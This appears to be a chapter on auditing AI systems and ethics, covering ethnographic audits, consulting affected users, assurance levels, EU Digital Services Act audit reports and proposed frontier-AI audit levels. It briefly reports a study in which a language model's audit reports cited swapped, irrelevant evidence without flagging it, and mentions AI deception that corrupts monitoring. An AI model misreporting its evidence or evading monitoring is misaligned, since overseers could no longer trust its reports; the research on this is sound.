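The first and third benefits partly conflict. If the ethnographer persuades the developers to think differently, the trail no longer shows how they would have worked without an observer. The change may be good for the system's users, but it could mislead an auditor who wants to know how the company's other teams behave.

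Wu accepts that the method would take more resources than most audits and be harder to use on a large scale, and recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses of AI. Wu's fieldwork lasted at most three months, while the system had been in development for more than two years. An ethnographer also cannot explain the background to every line of code, so they need enough technical experience to recognise which changes matter.

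Technical skill also affected access. Being able to write some code let Wu join the lab's work. Wu noticed that people with more programming skill gained more trust and saw more of the system. An experienced ethicist who cannot program might therefore learn less than a mediocre one who can.

The same arrangement weakens independence. Wu's internship was paid, although the study was for a university thesis and had no separate funding. Wu also drew diagrams of a typical panel discussion and wrote a script telling the system how to summarise one. An auditor in this position would be assessing their own work and their colleagues' work. An outside body could pay the ethnographer and bar them from taking part in development, but Wu's account suggests that the lab might then show them less.

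Wu also says that nobody has yet tested the method in AI development. The three episodes are good evidence that an observer can record details that would probably never appear in a project file, but they do not show that an auditor who used these details would reach a more accurate verdict or find risks that a few well-chosen interviews would miss.

### Asking the people affected

A panel of experts or an ethnographer in a lab may not know what it is like to be affected by a system. The designers of the Copenhagen software did not consult callers or patients, reasoning that the patients were clinically dead and that callers did not care how an alert looked on the dispatcher's screen. Callers may not care about the alert, but those with strong accents have good reason to care whether the software recognizes their speech. The assessment team, which included patient representatives, recommended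 involving possible future callers and patients.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports on two projects that did involve users. The study interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be experiencing exploitation, and designed it with people who had lived experience. The designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no user accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets a conversation after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly.

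An auditor with ordinary privacy criteria might ask who can open the company's database and how long the company keeps the data. The chatbot could meet both criteria and still endanger a woman if her abuser picked up the phone and saw her last conversation on the screen. The auditor's list of values would include privacy, but none of the criteria would cover this threat.

The other project built a tool that screens for exploitation by asking workers about their conditions. A researcher who helped develop it said that meeting real users could "quickly change the direction" of the work. The tool asks workers whether they want help leaving their situation, so its operators do not have to infer this from other answers. The team also considered collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers judged the risk of harm to workers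 too high.

These are the developers' accounts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any survivors or workers, so the study cannot show whether those people felt heard or which features they had asked for. The decision about photographs was probably right, but the developers made it on the workers' behalf. People who are consulted also cannot report harms they do not know about, such as a low ranking for housing, until technical tests or records of use reveal them.

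### The same word with different meanings

The people Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed were all committed to fighting exploitation and used similar ethical words, but they meant different things by them. The chatbot's developer and an investigator who gathered information from the dark web could both truthfully tell an auditor that they protected privacy. For the developer, this meant leaving no trace that could expose a user. The investigator thought of it mainly as handling data lawfully after collecting it, and considered strict data protection a hindrance to finding victims.

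Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, users and constraints, rather than applying or failing to apply a finished one. They also argue that people's profession and employer influence what they notice. A concern can disappear at four points in this process. The table gives an example of each, with a question an auditor could ask.

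| Where the concern is lost | Example from the interviews | Question for an auditor to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | Asked about profiling by nationality or race, an investigator had little to say | Who from outside your profession has reviewed these indicators? |
| Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said that revenue had to come first | What did you weigh against this concern, and who decided? |
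| Nobody can act on it | A researcher wanted to work alongside future users but had no funding or mandate to do so | Who had the authority and the budget to change this? |
| It does not last | Some tools lapsed after staff left | Who maintains this safeguard now? |

An auditor who asks only whether staff know the company's principles would miss most of these losses. More ethics training would not have helped the researcher, who already knew what to do.

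People who had worked in more than one field seemed more willing to question their own categories. One interviewee, who had an academic background and built tools for police and border agencies, pointed out that a measure of vulnerability that prioritises only women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. This gives some support to Z-Inspection's use of mixed teams, though 14 interviews cannot show how often such experience makes a difference. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also relied on people's accounts of their work and did not observe it.

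An auditor should record what a team means by a value, compare this with the audit's stated definition and report the difference. Even if practitioners give values their meaning, judging each team by its own definition would let the investigator pass a privacy audit simply by defining privacy narrowly. Sometimes the team's definition will be the better one, as the chatbot developer's probably is, and the auditor should then propose changing the framework.

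### Turning a discovery into a criterion

None of these methods includes a complete procedure for making that change. In Z-Inspection, the experts agree on the issues and recommendations, and the organisation decides whether to follow them. Mapping places a new problem under an existing heading, so the list stays the same. The shared headings make reports look comparable, but two teams could put the same problem under different headings. In the diabetes case, most of the ethical issues had several possible mappings.

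Wu does not say who would decide that an observation in an audit trail deserves a new principle, and accepts that results from the trails would not be immediately comparable across cases. In consultations, the people affected may raise a problem but have no say in what happens next. Different groups will also raise different problems, so two audits based only on consultation could cover quite different problems.

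Someone therefore has to manage the framework separately. At the hypothetical hospital, for example, the nurse said some patients thought a follow-up call meant they were dying. The auditor can recommend that the hospital ask a sample of patients what they thought the call meant. If the fear is common, the auditor can draft a criterion: "Before patients go home, the hospital explains why a nurse may call. Every six months it asks a sample of them what they understood, and it rewrites the explanation if more than one in 20 thought a call meant they were dying."

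The hospital should not decide alone whether to adopt this criterion, because it could then reject any test it expected to fail. Patients know more about the fear, but they may not know what records the hospital can produce, and the auditor has no authority to make promises for the hospital. A panel representing all three could settle the wording and the threshold, and publish its reasons and any dissent.

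The new criterion also affects comparisons with earlier audits. Suppose the hospital's ratings on five criteria were 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4 in the first year. In the second year nothing has changed, but the auditor adds the criterion about fear and gives it a 1:

| | First year, five criteria | Second year, same five | Second year, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

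A reader who compared the first column with the last would think the hospital had become much worse. The auditor can prevent this by numbering each version of the framework and reporting the second year's results under both versions. Removing the criterion on which a hospital rated worst has the opposite effect, making the hospital appear to improve.

The auditor can also rate the first year on the new criterion if the old evidence is good enough, for example if the hospital already had survey answers from that year. If the only evidence is one nurse's remark, the auditor should leave the first year unrated, because the remark does not show how many patients were afraid.

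The auditor can also make a new criterion provisional for one audit, much as Eticas did with its category for AI agents. The hospital would see its rating for patients' fear in the second year, but the rating would not count towards the overall result until the third. This gives the hospital fair notice and lets the auditor find out whether the criterion works. The delay is harder to justify if the newly found risk could kill someone, and the auditor should then tell the hospital about it at once and update the framework later.

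## How much assurance a qualitative audit can give

Readers of a hospital's audit report need to know how far they can trust its ratings. Auditors call this confidence assurance, and in most fields they offer it at two levels. For reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the hospital met the criterion in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes something weaker, such as "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the hospital failed to meet the criterion." An auditor who had only read the hospital's policy and spoken to one manager could truthfully write that second sentence, and a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding that the hospital met the criterion.

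### When the criterion is a value

Either level requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is reliable and relevant to the claim. To check whether a company earned €10 million, an auditor can match invoices to bank records until the unexplained remainder is too small to matter. An auditor can't check a promise to respect patients' dignity this way, because there is no total to match. Twenty interviews with managers would be plenty of evidence about what managers believe but hardly any about how patients feel when the nurse calls, and interviewing more managers would not help.

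A report can look well supported even when its evidence is irrelevant. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using technical evidence about how another model processed each passage. The reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each. When Yoo swapped in evidence from a different passage without telling the model, the reports cited nearly as many. Reviewers judged 39 of these 60 reports to be largely right about the policy while badly misusing the evidence, and only three of the 39 contained a warning that the evidence was weak. A stronger model might do better, but anyone who relies on an audit report, whoever wrote it, should check whether a few of the cited records, such as meeting minutes, support the claims.

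An auditor also has to decide how large a failure must be before it changes the opinion, a limit known as the materiality threshold. In accounts this is a sum of money. For a value, the same overall failure rate can be harmless or serious, depending on who suffers the failures. Suppose an online platform removed 10,000 posts and the auditor checks a random sample of *n* removals. If a share *p* of all the removals was wrong, the chance that the sample contains no mistake is approximately:

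(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, a sample of 59 has just under a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. An auditor who finds 59 correct removals can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all removals were wrong. Now suppose that 200 of the posts were in a minority language, and that the platform got half of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is only 1%, well below the 5% threshold, and a sample of 59 has a 55% chance of missing every mistake, yet people who write in that language face an error rate of 50%. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which removals were wrong, but people often dispute this.

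Independence means that the auditor has nothing to gain from a particular result and that the audited organisation cannot influence the result. In a financial audit, accounting standards settle most of what counts as revenue, so the main threats to independence are fees and personal ties. In an ethics audit, someone also has to define the value being audited. At the hypothetical hospital, the choice of definition alone moved the fairness rating from 2 to 5. An auditor who accepts the hospital's definition without question therefore gives up much of their independence, even if they have no financial tie to the hospital.

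### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has made auditors give opinions on such matters at a large scale. The law regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the companies behind these services must assess the systemic risks their services create, including illegal content, harm to elections and public health, and negative effects on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. They must also reduce the risks, hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law, and publish the auditor's report. Most of the services are social networks, shops and search engines that use AI to recommend or moderate content. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search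 engines in August 2026.

The criteria are legal, but fundamental rights are also values that people can interpret in conflicting ways. A further EU regulation on conducting the audits requires a "reasonable level of assurance" about the controls that reduce these risks (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025, *Doing Audits Right?*). The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors have also issued disclaimers, declining to give an opinion. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company then reports what it has done about them.

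The auditors used methods familiar from other qualitative audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial statements. Its methods include inspecting records, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people, confirming facts with outsiders, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. The EU's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for any of these.

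### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in 23 second-round reports and compares them with those in the 19 first-round reports. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such audits lead to progress.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
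| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Conclusions on individual obligations improved, but the overall opinions hardly changed. This would make sense if a few failures are enough to make an overall opinion negative. In 2025, only one service, the pornography site Stripchat, received a fully positive opinion.

The overall opinions are also hard to compare. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation, but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. A reader who saw only the overall opinions would think that X had done worse.

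The results for particular obligations in 2025 say more about values:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content, without delay, what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

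An auditor can see that a notification is missing or late, whereas nobody has settled what an adequate assessment of a risk to free expression looks like. This is the more likely explanation for the difference, though platforms might really be better at protecting fundamental rights than at sending notifications. The conclusions on a third obligation, to keep the documents behind risk assessments, support the first explanation. Compliance is easy to check, and 87% of the conclusions were positive. Auditors thus gave clear answers, good or bad, on narrow duties and mostly commented on broad ones. KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the rules on systemic risk and sees a need for further guidance.

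Companies published a third round of reports at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that lets readers compare passages across companies and years.

### When the company defines the criterion

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) expected the auditors to explain what they thought each obligation required. Instead, the accounting firm EY copied the text of the law into its report on Facebook as the "audit criteria" and added definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta, where Meta had any. The two companies had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and EY wrote in its assurance report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

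Meta defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. The law also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the person regionally for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Publishing the definitions is useful because regulators and campaigners can now dispute the threshold of seven. But an auditor who accepts Meta's definitions can give assurance only that Meta follows them.

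Without a definition, an auditor can also overlook a failure. The largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that users of Facebook and Instagram had to keep choosing this feed because the choice did not last. EY did not mention the problem. If EY had first asked what a real choice involves, one obvious criterion would have been that the setting stays on until the user changes it.

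One could defend EY's approach by citing the EU's audit rules, under which the criteria should draw on information from the company, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can only cover how to measure something, since the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA and not with a company's reading of it. He accepts that auditors who interpreted the law for themselves would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks the disagreement would help clarify what the law requires. His argument is persuasive for ethics audits too, provided that each auditor publishes its interpretation, because readers learn more from conflicting opinions with stated definitions than from matching opinions based on whatever the client preferred.

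The rules protecting children show that compliance can depend on how a platform defines a term. Platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova and colleagues report that, for Meta's platforms, reasonable certainty meant the age that users had entered themselves. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 would therefore count as an adult. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, later Commission guidelines on a related duty to keep minors safe no longer accept self-declared age on its own. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor can now cite them as a public benchmark against the company's own definition.

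### Evidence that readers cannot check

YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform told minors and adults apart, but they gave no method or accuracy figure. YouTube still received a positive conclusion. TikTok received a negative one on a different obligation, which concerns whether users can change how the platform recommends videos. Its auditor, KPMG, acknowledged that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes to the recommendation system during the year. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit limits reach negative conclusions while unsupported claims pass.

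Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers saw only the public versions, so the missing method may be in a confidential annex. The researchers also propose an alternative, in which auditors use simulated accounts to test how platforms behave, and this may make them especially alert to technical gaps. Even so, if admitting a gap harms the client, auditors have a reason to write vaguely. A separate "no conclusion" result, with the reason for it, would let auditors admit a gap without implying that the platform had failed.

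The largest gap in assurance concerns recommendation systems. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not always work as intended. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY did say it had examined the algorithms as far as the obligations in question required. Even so, its opinion on how YouTube manages risks to fundamental rights covers the documentation about recommendations much better than the recommendations themselves.

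A platform's own explanations cannot fill this gap. Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment with TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who inspected the explanations would have found that they existed and were easy to read, but it took a test to show that many were false.

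*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assessment of risks to fundamental rights as "methodologically underspecified". A court may decide simply whether a company violated a right, but interference with a right comes in degrees, so somebody has to judge how severe, widespread and reversible it is. The paper proposes a decision tree that leads the assessor from a part of the platform to the people it may put in a vulnerable position, the right at stake, and any justification for interfering with that right. The tree also requires separate materiality thresholds for each type of risk and, where relevant, for vulnerable users. These thresholds would expose the errors in the minority-language example above. The team developed the tree in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts and tried it on two invented users, so it remains uncertain whether two audit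 firms using it would reach the same answers.

### Withheld opinions and a replaced auditor

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on how these platforms assessed and reduced systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating them. For Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for this reason. The European Contact Group, which represents the firms that sell these audits, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared legal liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

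The official argument would justify withholding almost any audit opinion, since an auditor can nearly always imagine that someone else holds relevant evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip a provision under investigation, and points out that EY praised Facebook's cooperation. An auditor could give an opinion on the available evidence and state that an investigation is under way.

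FTI Consulting did this for X, formerly Twitter, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. X told FTI it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but it could not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online but limiting how far they spread. It treated this policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider that leaving the posts up might itself create risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently, and hired another auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

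Of the 19 first-round platforms, 17 kept the same audit firm. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and other EU rules require companies to rotate them so that the two do not become too close. But X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold conclusions. The change also improves the overall figures, because KPMG's percentages for individual obligations exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. Replacing a negative conclusion with none therefore lowers the share of negative conclusions, although nobody has shown that the company fixed anything.

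### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

Auditing the largest AI developers raises the same problem with higher stakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best in the world. Some of its authors would gain from wider auditing because they work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, such as Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. The proposal concerns safety and security rather than ethics in general, but it specifies more precisely than the DSA what an auditor must see before claiming a given degree of confidence.

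| Level | Length | Access beyond interviews and documents | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a system, with its safety filters on or off | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training data and logs; records of computing power | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; skilled fraud |
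| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the computer chips; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

Auditors use interviews and documents at every level, but in different ways. At level 1 the auditor largely believes what staff say about how the company works. At level 2 the auditor compares decision records with what people in several departments say, and repeats some of the company's own tests. Interviews help the auditor find out who wrote a document and under what pressure, and so judge how much to trust it.

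An audit like AstraZeneca's does not match any single level on this scale. Its interviews and project reviews resemble the organisational half of level 2, but without model tests it would not meet even the technical requirements of level 1. A single level for the whole report would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to state a level of assurance for each conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses the part examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A company might have one well-controlled public product and several riskier internal ones, or might loosen a safety filter the week after the audit. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. An ethics auditor could write, for example, that a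 rating for human oversight holds only while nurses can reorder the list.

Audits that give more assurance cost more. The researchers estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The researchers acknowledge that some other professions would not call level 1 an audit, and that nobody could carry out a level 4 audit when they wrote.

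### More proposals than audits

People judge a kind of assurance partly by how often auditors' favourable opinions later turned out to be wrong. Much of the research on AI auditing cannot provide this information. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with audits of system integration, meaning how an AI system's parts work with one another, with other systems, and with the people around them. About two-thirds of the 58 (65.5% in the results section, "over 66%" in the discussion) proposed an audit or described a concept instead of applying an existing method.

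The researchers compared the 58 documents with what the aerospace industry expects of an audit. Aircraft auditors are external and independent, and they follow a recognised standard. Fewer than half of the AI documents used the word "auditor" for anyone involved, nearly three-quarters relied on an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents contained more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities.

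These figures do not describe AI audits in general. The review covers one kind of audit, its search ended in November 2024, and academic databases contain few of the reports that companies commission, most of which stay internal. The 58 do include some real audits, among them the AstraZeneca study. Still, the review is a reason for caution when someone offers "reasonable assurance" about an AI system's ethics. In accounting, the phrase rests on a shared standard and a long history of disputes over what it requires. An auditor who uses it for a new method should explain what evidence would have led to the opposite opinion.

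### Who pays the auditor

Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the fee never to depend on the result, but they think this is not enough because an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm that earned $3 million in annual fees, including $1 million from one audit, would get a third of its income from that client. The researchers concede that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit. From level 3 upwards, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company, and they call for progress on other ways to fund audits by the end of 2026.

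They also want auditors to set their own measures and thresholds instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would be recorded. These safeguards work best together. An auditor who is free to define fairness but afraid of losing the client may choose a definition the client can meet. Secure funding doesn't let an auditor challenge a definition if the contract, like EY's with Meta, forbids interpretation.

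The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will soon put some of this into practice in the United States. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may sign their contracts before they know the standards. If a contract fixes the company's own criteria in December, the auditor could end up in EY's position. Letting the auditor adopt the January standards, and add to them, would avoid this.
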